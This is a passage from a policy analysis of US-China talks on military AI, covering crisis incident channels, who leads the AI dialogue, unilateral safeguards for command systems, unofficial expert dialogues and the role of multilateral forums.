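American commanders who trusted an incident channel to calm tensions after a collision might send more drones towards the Chinese coast. Beijing relies partly on the danger of collisions to discourage American surveillance, so Chinese officers could see the channel as encouraging flights they want to stop.

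This effect would have to be large to cancel out the benefit. If a channel kept 40 per cent of accidents from growing into crises, the two militaries would have to cause 67 per cent more accidents to bring the number of crises back to its old level (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). There is little sign of such an increase at sea, where dangerous incidents between American and Soviet ships became less common after the 1972 agreement, although relations were also improving at the time.

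The two governments can reduce the temptation by using the channel to explain accidents without excusing them. If the same unit had three claimed accidents in a year, officials could raise the pattern at a review. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", aisafetychina reports.

### Can Treasury-led talks reach the armed forces?

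Economic officials lead the AI dialogue, and they may never discuss missile units and warning systems. Two of the separate military channels met in November 2026. Global Times calls the crisis communication group's meeting in Washington its fourth, while UA.News calls it the first. If it was the fourth, the group is older than the current AI dialogue, and its officers have already had several chances to raise AI. The published accounts of the November meeting do not mention AI.

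Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would keep Bessent and He Lifeng in charge but put nuclear command and control on the initial agenda. Senior officials would meet every three months, and working groups would continue between meetings. Bishop, who drafted the proposal with the help of an AI model, doubts that it is politically feasible. Stokes and Remler would instead have the presidents set principles and order officials in the military talks to work out the details, including what human control means in nuclear operations.

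Either arrangement could work if officers attend and are allowed to discuss software. Otherwise, the talks would face what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers understand the technology but governments have the power to decide. The gap is wider in military talks because the technical experts may not know how commanders use their products.

Stokes and Remler are confident that American diplomats would start with an advantage because Washington has an established policy on military AI. But that policy is less settled than they suggest, because Hegseth ordered officials in a January memorandum to align existing guidance with a strategy that prioritizes speed.

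### What a government can do alone

A government can protect its own command systems without another country's agreement. It can require logs, test models on disguised vehicles and give officers more time for each target. It can also check whether its own forces comply, which no treaty on software currently allows a rival to do. These steps also protect against criminals and third countries, and they reveal little to Beijing. Washington adopted, without Chinese consent, a rule that a human must take part in informing a president's nuclear decision, which goes further than anything the two countries have agreed on.

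Unilateral measures do not repair the rival's systems, so even flawless American software would leave both countries exposed to Chinese errors.

A rival may also misread what a government does alone. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team concluded that the carrier was now ideally placed to launch attacks and harder to hit. Explaining the move might have helped, although the Chinese team might not have believed the explanation. If Washington secretly made its warning software less prone to false alarms, this would not reassure Beijing.

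A state can sometimes make its rival safer without a negotiated exchange. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without exposing secrets about the weapons. Washington could similarly publish a method for catching false alarms, and Chinese engineers could test it without trusting whoever wrote it.

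### What experts can do without authority

Unofficial talks continued through the two years when the governments held no formal AI dialogue. CISS describes meetings on loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks and terminology. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West.

Participants in unofficial talks can propose ideas that officials cannot yet endorse, and can drop them if the other side objects. A diplomat who made the same proposals would commit a government to defending them. Before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations, which The Straits Times summarises in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wanted a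 shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words to justify different levels of automation.

These experts cannot answer an emergency call or order a military unit to stop its AI agent. They may also misjudge what governments will accept, as the gap between Kimmel's two groups suggests. The talks also need people who can travel, and Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have increasingly limited opportunities to meet. Xiao wants meetings held online or in third countries where participants need not fear political consequences.

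### Bringing in other governments

A bilateral agreement leaves out Russia, India, Pakistan and every other state that could start a crisis with military AI. International forums can include them, and a rule that many countries support is harder to dismiss as a deal between two powers. But a conference cannot handle an urgent accident notice, and neither the US nor the Chinese military would show it secret logs.

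Washington and Beijing also favour different forums. Stokes and Remler report that 54 other countries support the framework for responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023. China has not joined it. Sandia National Laboratories found that the two governments disagree about the United Nations' role in governing AI. Beijing supports the UN's work on the issue and has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some in Washington see as a rival institution.

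A separate series of international summits on responsible military AI has lost support from both the United States and China. Both countries endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country endorsed the declaration from the third, in Spain in February 2026. The summits can still develop ideas and secure commitments from other armies, but the two largest military AI powers cannot currently use them to learn what to expect of each other.

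Direct talks between Biden and Xi produced a one-sentence statement on nuclear weapons in 2024 that larger forums had not. Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, according to the article in Mint. It had no veto over a bilateral statement, although China had to accept some public distance from Russia, its partner.

Sun Chenghao wants to take that statement to the other nuclear powers and the United Nations, and the Carnegie analysis similarly treats American and Chinese work as a foundation for global rules. Cai Cuihong warns against letting AI governance become a closed club of a few technological powers, as aisafetychina reports. Both concerns affect when Washington and Beijing should invite other governments. Moscow may block the wording again if it joins early, but some governments may reject rules they had no part in writing if they are invited only after the text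 is settled.
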